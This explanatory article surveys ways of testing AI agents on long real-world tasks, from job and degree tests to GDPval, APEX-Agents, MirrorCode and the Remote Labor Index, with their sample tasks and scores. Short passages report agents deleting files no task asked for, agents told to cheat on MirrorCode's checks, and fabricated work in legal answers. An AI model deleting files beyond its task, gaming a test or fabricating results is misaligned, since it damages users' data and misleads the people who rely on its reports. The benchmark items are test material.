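# Testing AI agents on long real-world tasks: freelance work, video games and university degrees

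## What these tests are and who proposed them

Developers usually measure an AI system with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or short tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. For about twenty years, some researchers have proposed slower tests of whether a machine can succeed at something that would take a person days, months or years. These include holding a paid job, completing freelance projects, learning unfamiliar video games, and graduating from a university. Most of these proposals began as ways to recognise artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people can. Definitions vary; *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

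An exam question such as "What is the floor area of this room?" comes with a drawing, has one right answer and takes a minute. A freelance job to produce a client's floor plan starts with a vague message and a folder of files, some of them irrelevant. Whoever takes the job has to work out what the client wants, choose the software, catch their own mistakes and decide when the plan is good enough to send. Earning a degree also involves meeting deadlines and prerequisites over several years and dealing with other people.

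### How an agent works through a task

A model is an AI system that takes in text or images and produces an output, usually text. To open a file or send an email, it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. People who work on games call this a harness. An agent is a model running in a loop inside a scaffold. It takes an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops.

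Suppose a client sends a hand-drawn sketch of a flat, six photographs and the message "need a clean floor plan by Friday". The scaffold passes the message to the model along with a list of tools. The model replies with a command to open the sketch, and the scaffold runs it and returns the image. The model reads the dimensions and writes a short script to draw the plan. The scaffold runs the script, and the resulting picture shows a bedroom wall sticking out into the corridor. The model then opens the photographs, finds that it misread a 1 as a 7, and corrects the script. The loop continues until the model marks the work as finished or the budget runs out.

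If the model had missed the crooked wall, the wrong number would have passed into every later drawing. Long-horizon tasks are hard because each step depends on earlier ones in this way. These are tasks with many dependent steps that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer.

An agent can also succeed illegitimately. If the architect's finished plan of the same flat is on a public website, the agent may find and copy it, or the model may have learned it in training. Contamination means that a test's answers, or close guides to them, are in the training data or available to the agent online.

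### Jobs and degrees

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, wrote that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the passage. Nilsson wanted a system with modest built-in abilities that could learn, and be taught, any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose program for each one.

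To pass what Nilsson called the employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, or at least the economically important ones. Employers need not have actually given them those jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. The test leaves open who judges whether a program can do a job. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, suggested drawing up a standard list of important jobs and having examiners give the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI conceded that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams.

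Licensing exams have two advantages, according to Staneva, writing for the OECD. The pass mark gives a minimum human standard even where nobody has published human candidates' scores, and exam writers choose the items by analysing what people in the occupation do. Ackerman, also writing for the OECD, says that the trade tests of the First World War took many forms, from self-reported background to multiple choice, and that the most successful were practical tests in which candidates had to demonstrate the skill.

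In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed "Online School Tests", in which a machine would try to succeed in existing online courses. By 2011 this had become the robot college student test, which Goertzel and Wigmore described in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* as passing university while being judged exactly as a human student would be. In a 2012 version, which MIRI quotes, the robot must enrol, take classes in the same way as people, and get its degree. The university's ordinary grading determines the result, so nobody has to invent a scoring scheme.

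Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017) reported that a robot named Bina48 had completed a 16-week course in the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California, alongside 31 human classmates. The instructor had worked with the robot's developers to prepare it, and wanted it to build rapport with the class. This is very weak evidence of general ability, because it was only one course and the instructor was not an independent judge. More recent work has mostly tested software agents instead, as in StuLife, a simulated university career.

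Goertzel and Wigmore also had a reason for preferring whole achievements to partial ones. Human-level intelligence might need ten components working together, and a system with only six of them might be able to do hardly anything. If a simpler, specialised program can also beat that system on any given task, then specialised programs will outscore the half-built general system on every intermediate test. Scores on those tests would then be a poor measure of progress towards human-level intelligence, and completing half a degree would be less than half as much evidence of it as completing a whole one. Goertzel and Wigmore offered this as a conjecture and said plainly that they had not proved it.

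### Many games instead of one

Chess showed that a single impressive achievement can be a misleading sign of general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Machines later beat the best human players, but as MIRI noted in 2013, AGI still seemed decades away. Researchers who continued to see games as useful tests therefore proposed testing a machine on many of them.

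Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, started from a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that fully describes it. The sum runs over all computable environments, and the weight 2^(−K) makes simple ones count for more. Nobody can calculate the result, because K is incomputable, and the formula doesn't account for how long the agent takes to think. Schaul and colleagues replaced K with a computable measure (the length of an actual description plus the logarithm of the running time), kept only games, took a random sample of them, and measured the agent's performance by each game's own score.

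Schaul and colleagues also gave the agent a time budget to divide between learning and evaluation. Rewards earned while learning do not count, and the agent chooses when to switch to evaluation but cannot switch back. They wanted to prevent a trick that simply rewarding improvement would allow, where an agent could look clever by playing badly at the start.

Adams and colleagues described a version closer to how people play. The machine receives only the picture and sound, acts only through a controller, and has no access to the program behind the game. Its developers have not seen some of the games before the competition. The machine has to discover the rules by trying things, and testers record both its score and how long it took to learn. The proposers saw an advantage in the fact that non-specialists can tell whether it is winning. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016)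 later presented a general video game playing competition as a testbed for AGI.

*AI GameStore* (2026) continues this idea. Its ideal test would cover all the games that people have designed or ever will design, and it compares a machine with a typical human player who gets the same amount of playing time. The paper describes what it has implemented so far as a very small first step. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, is part of the same line of work.

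### Tests that developers cannot prepare for

By the 2020s the main worry had become that developers who knew a test's questions could tune their systems to them, even without meaning to. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus suggested an annual AGI benchmarking event as a remedy. The organisers would test the most general AI systems available on a set of tasks, which they would change each year without telling developers what was coming. They wanted a numerical score so that they could rank systems by generality and forecasters could predict the next year's results.

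Steve Newman's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2023) proposed asking whether an AI can hold down a job. Newman argued that job interviews would not settle this, because their questions need little context and so miss the weaknesses of language models, and that a trial project that takes a skilled person days would reveal more. Newman separately published concrete milestones, such as an agent resolving a given percentage of the open requests on public software projects, with the project's maintainers deciding whether to accept each change, or fulfilling a given percentage of the job requests on a marketplace such as Fiverr.

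Newman was trying to avoid proxies, which are easy-to-mark substitutes for the real task. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, without being able to practise law. Newman also wanted to rule out success on a technicality, such as the 1984 publication of a book whose main appeal was that a computer program had written it. Newman pointed out a flaw in the marketplace milestones, too. Once AI can do a certain kind of job, people stop posting it and only the jobs AI cannot do remain, so an agent could improve without its score rising. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by using a fixed set of freelance projects that people have already completed.

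In January 2026 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, proposed a new version of the Turing test called the Turing-AGI Test. In the original test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) observed that contestants in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on it, did well by imitating human typing errors. In Ng's version, the candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of remote work and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

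The best feature of Ng's proposal is that the judge can design any job, because developers cannot tune a system to work that nobody has invented yet. This freedom is also the main problem, since two judges may set work of very different difficulty, and a machine that passes one judge's version might fail the other's. Ng does not specify how many judges or jobs a pass should require. A test with a single job would have the same flaw Ng sees in fixed benchmarks, that each measures only a sliver of intelligence. A serious version would need many jobs, and human candidates doing the same ones.

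### What a long task can bring out

People who argue for tests of this kind often cite three properties that short questions hardly measure. The first is agency, which means setting sub-goals, starting actions unprompted and pursuing an aim over time. An agent drawing the floor plan shows agency when it notices that the sketch gives no ceiling height and writes to the client to ask, though nobody told it to check. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply consciousness or desire.

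Continual learning is getting better through experience after training has ended, and keeping the improvement. In Ng's call centre, a supervisor might correct the agent's handling of refunds on Monday. If the agent handles a different customer's refund properly on Thursday without a reminder, that is a sign of continual learning. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks. A sign of reliability would be ten comparable floor plans that are all fit to send, since a single successful run can't show consistency, however long it is.

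### Whether a human credential means the same for a machine

Employers treat a degree as evidence of abilities beyond writing essays, such as learning an unfamiliar subject and meeting a deadline. They can make similar inferences from a work record. These inferences work fairly well because human abilities tend to go together, and because some abilities are so common that nobody tests for them.

*Beyond the Turing Test* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that this habit breaks down when the strong performance comes from an AI program, whose competence may be far narrower than any person's. In the discussion under the 2011 post, Goertzel gave the example of verbal analogies. People who are good at them tend to have many other useful skills, but the programs that solved them at the time had none.

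Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, traces the problem to how people design exams. Examiners leave out basic abilities that they assume every person has. No exam gives marks for "I don't know", for instance, though knowing when to stop and ask matters a great deal at work. Examiners also set the difficulty for people. In one of Davis' examples, a program might explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron as it melts, yet fail to answer whether one can fold a watermelon. Current models can answer the watermelon question, and many of Davis' other examples are similarly out of date. The argument still holds as long as machines and people have different strengths and weaknesses, because a machine's good result on one task is then a poor guide to how it will do on another.

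Long tasks partly answer this, because they use many of the abilities that exams leave out. An agent that never checks its work will probably not get through a month of real projects. But a system might still pass by being what Adams and colleagues called a "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs, one for each task on the list, plus something to choose between them. Their partial answer was that if the tasks require learning, even the narrow programs must be able to learn. Richard Loosemore, replying to Goertzel and Wigmore, wanted to see a history of how the system had acquired its skills. Goertzel thought developers could fake that too, by building in the finished skill and releasing it in stages.

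In *When AI can pass all online courses at all universities*, Robbins argues that an AI with an invented background could already enrol, do the work and earn a whole degree, and asks what the degree would then mean. It would show that the system can pass those courses under those conditions. A tester would have to check directly whether the same system would admit ignorance to a client, or do as well on its fortieth project as on its first.

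## Choosing between realistic tasks and scores that can be checked

In tests of agents on long tasks, realism and verifiable scoring conflict. A test is realistic to the extent that it keeps the features of the real activity, such as vague requests, irrelevant material, other people and delayed feedback. Verifiable scoring means deciding whether the agent succeeded by a fixed check that gives the same result whoever runs it, such as a software test or a game's win screen. Most real work has no such check, and changing a task to allow one usually makes it less realistic.

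### What an automatic check requires

Suppose a program, rather than a person, has to mark the floor plan from the earlier example. Every agent must get the same inputs, or their scores cannot be compared. The sketch and the six photographs are easy to keep the same, but the client is not, because one agent might ask about the ceiling height and another about the furniture, and they would get different information. Testers usually avoid this by removing the client and putting everything the agent needs into the first message. The agent then never has to find out what somebody wants by talking to them, or redo the plan because the client dislikes it.

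The program also needs a known end state to compare the plan with. It can check that the bedroom is 3.7 metres wide and that the file is a PDF, but not that the plan is "clean". The tester has to replace that word with a scale, a line thickness and a list of labels, so the request is no longer vague. Even tests with human graders tend to spell out such details. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes a task to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The agent is given a description of each musician's equipment and told to number the monitor speakers counterclockwise from stage right.

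The end state must also exist when the agent stops working. An agent's kitchen plan could pass a test in October, before a fitter discovers in March that the units don't fit the wall. Testers could wait for results like this, but the scores would come too late to be much use and would partly depend on the fitter.

Finally, the environment has to be closed, because websites change and other people interfere. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that two of the public tasks in GDPval, a test of office work, relied on web sources that were already inaccessible. About 5% of the tasks assumed a date that has since passed. One requested an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is probably easier for an agent with web access to write once the half-year is over.

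A task can include irrelevant files and still have a score that can be checked, because a tester can keep a messy folder unchanged between runs as easily as a tidy one. Testers usually leave such files out because somebody has to create them, and because any extra file might support a second defensible answer. A task can also have unstated requirements, as long as the tester knows what they are and the agent could work them out from the material.

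Two recent tests take this approach. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) because, in its experience, models struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. Maintainers of public software projects wrote the criteria for whether they would accept a change to their code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The new tasks are also larger, so the drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from unstated requirements. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents do 50 tax assignments, which include 1,789 files in total, and have to notice problems that the client may have overlooked. The best model passes 10.8% of attempts, though a pass requires 95% of the marks.

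### Win screens, clients and grades

Games, freelance projects and degrees each come with a verdict of their own, so a tester does not have to invent one.

A game's win screen is the easiest result to check. A program can recognise it, and everyone who sees it will agree that the agent won. But it doesn't show how the agent won. The agent may have needed a thousand attempts, remembered a published walkthrough, or relied on a harness that did most of the navigation. The game's designer has also defined success in advance, which freelance clients often don't do.

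A client's acceptance reflects much that a game's win screen doesn't measure. The client can recognise a clean floor plan without having to define one, and can ask for changes. But acceptance is one person's opinion. A client in a hurry may accept a poor plan, and a client with no training may not notice that a load-bearing wall is missing. A tester also can't send the same client forty versions of the plan and expect a fresh judgement each time. The Remote Labor Index therefore uses evaluators who imagine themselves as a reasonable client. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what helps such evaluators judge as a paying customer would, and not just by appearances.

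A degree combines dozens of grades, so one careless marker matters less, and the university already pays for the marking. But coursework usually comes with a syllabus and fairly exact instructions. Grades also don't measure the basic abilities that, as Davis observed, examiners assume everybody has. Nor do they show whether the student could still do the work a year later, or do it for someone who hadn't spelled out the question.

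Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recommends using existing human judging wherever possible. On the organisation's podcast, Burnham gave the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Judges marked Google's anonymous solutions through the same process as the students' work. Two judges mark each solution using detailed guidelines, which they extend when an unexpected approach turns up. Burnham suggested that short-story competitions could work similarly, and Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, proposed peer review of scientific papers. Such judging is credible because people developed it to assess other people, but it is slow, and testers cannot repeat it for every new model.

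### Three tests of work

Adamczewski sorts benchmarks by whether a fixed algorithm, an AI model or human judges score them. GDPval uses human judges, APEX-Agents an AI model, and MirrorCode an algorithm.

OpenAI researchers built GDPval to cover a wide range of office work. It includes 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2026). Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective customer from a spreadsheet of prices. Human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer or declare a tie. They can reward a well-judged document without needing a list of everything that makes it good. But the agent receives only the files it needs and cannot ask questions.

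*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a messier setting. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They sent emails, did research and produced documents, with one person playing the customer. Each project produced a "world" of 166 files on average, and experts wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by using these files. The designers turned off web search so that others could reproduce the results.

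The experts also wrote a rubric for each task, a short list of statements that are either true or false of the agent's answer. An automated judge (an AI model that scores another model's work) checks each statement separately. This works best when the answer is definite, so the tasks in APEX-Agents include the clutter of a real office but leave out the vague requests. Every prompt specifies the kind of output required, and 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written message. One asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, rounded to two decimal places.

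A rubric also leaves out whatever its author did not think to include. In the first APEX-Agents runs, 36 of 30,720 attempts deleted files, although no task involved deleting anything. Vidgen and colleagues counted these deletions separately because the rubrics cover only what a complete answer needs. Some newer tests penalize problems their criteria don't cover. For example, the version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark described on Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* page gives no credit for work that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication.

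MirrorCode goes furthest towards automatic checking. Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, using the documentation, some example inputs, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. Its version passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it cannot pass just by storing the right answers. Scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so the agent's version cannot secretly run it. When the developers instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

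Contamination remains possible because the original programs are open-source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others that they seemed to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation does not explain most of the results, but cannot rule out that it helps.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | MirrorCode |
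|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 office tasks in 44 occupations | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | Rebuilding 25 existing programs |
| Human time | About 7 hours on average | About 2 hours on average | Perhaps several weeks for one of the harder programs solved (a developer's guess) |
| Material | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files | Documentation, examples and a working copy |
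| Web access | Yes | No | No |
| Scoring | Experts compare the work with a professional's | An AI model applies a rubric | Output must match exactly |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% wins or ties | 30% of tasks passed | Not yet released |
| Latest top score | 84.9% wins or ties (April 2026) | 59.1% of tasks passed (November 2026) | 56% (June 2026) |

The GDPval figure in the last row, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, means that graders preferred the professional's work in only about 15% of comparisons. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results from GDPval-AA, the version run by Artificial Analysis, which compares models only with each other. It rates them with Elo, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with a rating of 1866, which is 266 points above the model that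 anchors the scale. On the usual Elo formula, it should win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The next two models are within ten points of Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than the margin of error. These ratings are useful for choosing a model, but even a rising rating doesn't show whether the work is as good as a professional's.

The APEX-Agents scores need similar care. Qwen4 Max's 59.1% comes from Artificial Analysis' own runs, so some of the rise since February may be due to differences in set-up. Mercor, which created the test, reports much higher figures on its leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, where the best models score 76.7% in law, 86.9% in investment banking and 95.3% in consulting. But the leaderboard now covers 240 tasks, and its main measure is the average share of criteria that an agent meets, which gives credit for incomplete work. In the original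 study, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average but fully completed only 24.0% of the tasks.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode at launch with 56%, while every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and allows up to ten times as much computation per attempt, so its scores can't be compared with those in the original paper.

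Agents had already done better on MirrorCode during its development than Adamczewski expected. One of the programs they rebuilt has about 16,000 lines of code, and Adamczewski guessed, very speculatively, that an engineer without AI would need several weeks for it. Adamczewski thinks the exact specification partly explains this, because the agent can tell how much it still has to do. It can run the visible tests at any time and see which ones fail. Someone drawing a floor plan for a client has no comparable tests. An automatic check can therefore make a task easier as well as less realistic, so success on a precisely specified task lasting weeks is weak evidence that an agent could do a vague task of the same length.

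### Why a high score would not mean a whole job is automated

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs. In all three tests, the agent receives one prompt, works alone and hands in one set of results. People at work usually go back and forth with others to find out what is wanted, agree on requirements and respond to criticism. They also have to consider their company's policies and strategy, which these tests leave out. APEX-Agents' messy folders only partly make up for this.

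A survey by Vidgen and colleagues suggests that tests of core professional work leave out much of the working day. They asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spent their time, and used the answers to design the test tasks. Core professional activities took up only 47% of their time. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent that did all the core work perfectly might make some of those meetings unnecessary, but the test scores cannot show whether it would.

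Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking results. This seems right, and it means that low scores can be more informative about automation than high ones. An agent that cannot do a self-contained piece of a job, even with clear instructions, cannot yet do the whole job. This holds only if the agent had suitable tools, and Brand and Burnham suspected that the custom tools in APEX-Agents were holding models back.

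### How much of work the tests cover

Results are much easier to check in some occupations than in others. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) looked at 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, management, and computing and mathematics. An AI model listed the materials and tools each task needed and judged whether a practical remote exam was feasible. Only 149 of the tasks, about 7%, could be tested with a text-only exam that needed no tools. The share ranged from about 3% to 10% across occupation groups. For these 149 tasks, the model wrote the exam, an answer key and a program to mark the answers. It discarded exams whose own answer key did not get full marks.

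The study shows that a text-only exam could cover little of the work even in these computer-based occupations, but some of the other 90% or more may still be possible to check automatically. The study excluded images, spreadsheet software and web search, all of which agents can now use, and MirrorCode shows that a test can allow tools and still be scored automatically. The figure also relies on an estimate by one model of what an exam could cover.

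In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared existing tests with the whole American labour market. They collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and had an AI model match a sample of the tasks to the occupations and skills in a US government database. They checked 90 of the matches by hand and found around 90% agreement.

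The benchmarks focused heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. About 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. Legal work is 70% digital, but made up only 0.3% of the examples. The benchmarks often tested finding information and working with computers, but rarely tested dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. GDPval covered 48% of the occupational fields and 59% of the skills, the widest coverage of any single benchmark.

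Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and verify. Their explanation fits, but the study didn't test it against others. AI researchers also know more about programming than about law, and software companies are obvious customers for coding agents. The count treats every example alike, whether it involves clicking through a website or drafting a contract. Some fields have also gained tests since the count, including law, where Harvey's benchmark has 120 tasks in 24 practice areas. Even so, a tester who averages the scores of many existing benchmarks will mostly be measuring computer work with definite answers.

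### The case for narrow tests

Narrow tests are still useful because a tester can run one on a new model soon after its release, rerun it when the result looks odd, and compare models released a year apart. This is much harder with human judges, who are expensive and whose standards may drift.

Burnham argues that a good score is sound evidence of how an AI will do on similar tasks, as long as nobody cheated, and that most problems arise when people claim more than that. A high GDPval score means that people can hand self-contained pieces of office work to AI. This fits Burnham's experience over the past year, in which AI has become much better at writing reports that would take an expert up to a day. Brand and Burnham also expect progress on all three tests in their review to correlate with real usefulness, though they did not measure this.

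Adamczewski is less confident. If somebody in 2020 had described AI that could answer graduate-level science questions, Adamczewski would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than followed. GDPval presents its scores as a possible early indicator of automation, but Adamczewski doesn't think productivity statistics have matched their rise. This has happened with enough benchmarks that Adamczewski suspects long, messy tasks are inherently hard to turn into tests. Burnham replies that the scores did point to something important, citing the huge investment in AI and its growing revenue, even if people misjudged the effects and their timing.

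They agree that benchmarks are still worth having, and Burnham expects future ones to look more like case studies of messy real work, run every few months. A tester with a limited budget could run a narrow test on every new model, then pay for realistic projects and human judges when the narrow scores rise sharply.

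## Building a test from completed freelance projects

Testers can draw realistic projects from the many that freelancers have already finished and sold. Each includes a request, the client's files, a result that somebody accepted and a price. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists mostly of such projects. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, built it to measure how much remote work AI agents can do from start to finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

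### Collecting and cleaning the projects

The researchers began by listing the kinds of work the test might cover, using the 64 categories from Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. They also considered O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, but found it better suited to long-term jobs than to single projects. For example, one of its activities is "Read materials to determine needed actions", which describes almost any project.

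After ruling out some categories, the researchers posted a job advert in each of the others and paid freelancers for samples of past work. They recruited 358 people with verified Upwork accounts, who had done 89 jobs on average, and collected 550 projects from them. They paid an average of $41 per project, while the projects in the final set had originally cost over $600 on average.

Each project has a brief describing the work, a folder of input files, and the professional's deliverable. The professionals also reported their hours and price. Of the projects that passed review, 207 came from the adverts, 33 were works already online whose creators gave permission, and seven came from a search for rarer kinds of work, including some commissions. That makes 247, and a last round of checks presumably removed seven more to leave 240.

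To clean the projects, the researchers asked freelancers for missing files, blurred clients' faces, and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They rewrote every brief under three headings (work description, provided material and deliverables), keeping the client's wording where they could. They dropped any project that an outsider could not complete from the brief and files alone. The final set has 240 projects.

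One of them resembles the floor plan in the earlier example, but its brief is far more exact than "need a clean floor plan by Friday", because it has to include anything a client might otherwise have settled in conversation. The client wants three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the apartment. Each bathroom design needs at least three views, including one from above, with images at least 1,200 pixels on the long edge. The layouts must come as separate PDFs and together in one drawing file.

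The researchers also kept a project only if the professional's deliverable would satisfy a reasonable client. This excludes jobs that the freelancer botched or abandoned, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. Other freelancers given the same briefs would sometimes fail. To measure how often, testers would have to pay new people to do the same projects.

To limit contamination, the researchers published only ten projects and kept 230 private. None of the project descriptions can be found by searching the web. Parts of some deliverables are online, so they also block a list of websites.

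### Hours and prices

The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. A few very long projects, up to 450 hours, raised the average. To check that this average was typical, Mazeika and colleagues looked at 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found a similar one.

The projects have a total value of $143,991, a median price of $200, and a mean price of $632.60. The researchers have prices for 95% of the 240 projects, or about 228, and times for 84%. The mean covers only the projects with prices, so it is higher than the roughly $600 you get by dividing the total by 240.

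All these figures are approximate. Professionals reported them from memory or records and often rounded them. When they gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. If no client had paid for a project, its price is what the professional thought would be fair for doing the work again. The researchers did not adjust for inflation, although most projects with known dates are less than five years old.

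### What the filters leave out

The test covers remote work, so the researchers excluded jobs such as local photography. Other exclusions follow from the need to give every agent the same task and judge the result straight away. The researchers left out work that depends on talking to the client, such as tutoring, or on a team, such as project management. They also excluded open-ended contracts, work on a client's live website, and anything that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser. They left out search engine optimisation, which tries to move a website up in search results, because its effects take time to appear.

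The final set has no projects from 41 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues name 18 that their rules excluded, but at least 20 others were eligible, including bookkeeping, civil engineering and information security. A good RLI score is therefore no evidence of how well an agent would do in the missing categories.

The filters also remove much of the work within each remaining category. A freelancer who draws floor plans must first find the job and propose a price. After seeing a draft, the client may decide to move the kitchen, and the freelancer has to work out whether that is a small correction or a new job. RLI includes only the work from complete instructions to a first finished version, which is one reason Brand and Burnham question what even a very high score would show.

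Leaving out client contact probably makes the scores higher than they would be in real freelance work, while leaving out content writing and related categories makes them lower. The researchers dropped those categories because AI could already do many of the projects in them. This is sensible in a test meant to track progress, since projects that every agent passes don't help to tell agents apart. But because the two exclusions affect scores in opposite directions, an agent that completes 10% of RLI projects could complete a larger or smaller share of the jobs on Upwork.

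The mix of projects adds to this uncertainty. RLI has many projects in video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is closer to real freelance work than the mix in earlier tests. But they estimated the real mix from the names of Upwork's categories, and they acknowledge that actual jobs lean more towards software.

### Counting projects, dollars and comparisons

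RLI's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. Every project counts equally, whether it is a $50 logo or a $5,000 animation. "Dollars earned" adds up the professionals' prices for the projects that the agent completed, although nobody pays for the agent's work.

Suppose a test consists of four logos at $150 each and one house design at $1,400. Agent A completes only the logos, and Agent B completes only the house.

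| | Automation rate | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | $600 |
| Agent B | 20% | $1,400 |

A is ahead by projects and B by dollars. The same thing happened in the first RLI results, on a smaller scale. Grok 4 had a higher automation rate than GPT-5 (2.1% versus 1.7%), but GPT-5 earned $1,180 and Grok 4 only $858. Manus, the best agent by both measures, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, because its successes were mostly cheap projects.

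Dollars earned gives more weight to work that clients value more, but it can depend heavily on a single result. The most expensive RLI project cost $22,500, almost 16% of the total. An agent that completed it and failed everything else would earn more than ten times as much as Manus did. The automation rate is therefore the better main measure, and dollars earned is more useful for checking whether an agent succeeds only at small jobs.

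Mazeika and colleagues also calculate what they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if clients use AI wherever it is good enough and cheaper:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the professional's price for a project and A is the cost of the cheapest AI deliverable that completes it. If no AI completes the project, A is infinite and the client pays the professional. In the example above, if agent A makes each logo for $5 and agent B is unavailable, the five projects cost $1,420 instead of $2,000, a fall of 29%. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking which attempts failed, so a real client would save less.

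All three measures give no credit for a deliverable that is nearly good enough, so the researchers added Elo ratings. Evaluators see two agents' deliverables for the same project and say which is closer to completing it, or which is better if both are complete. The professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds that evaluators will prefer the higher-rated side's work. In the first results, the agents' ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus. ChatGPT agent came third by Elo but fifth by automation rate, so its failures were probably closer to acceptable than those of some agents that completed more projects.

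### Scores from 2025 to 2026

When Mazeika and colleagues published the test in October 2025, no agent scored above 2.5%. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and designed Halloween advertisements for Facebook.

Progress was slow at first. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported in mid-2026 that the top score had barely moved and was still below 5%. Within weeks that was out of date. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models, the best of which, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8%. These are some of the scores from the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with the number of projects that each percentage implies:

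| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83% | 2 |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

The percentages fit a total of 240 projects, although Scale Labs says the official scores come from the 230 private ones. For example, six out of 240 is exactly 2.5%, and no whole number out of 230 gives that figure. The ten public projects therefore seem to count too, which matters a little because newer models may have been trained on them.

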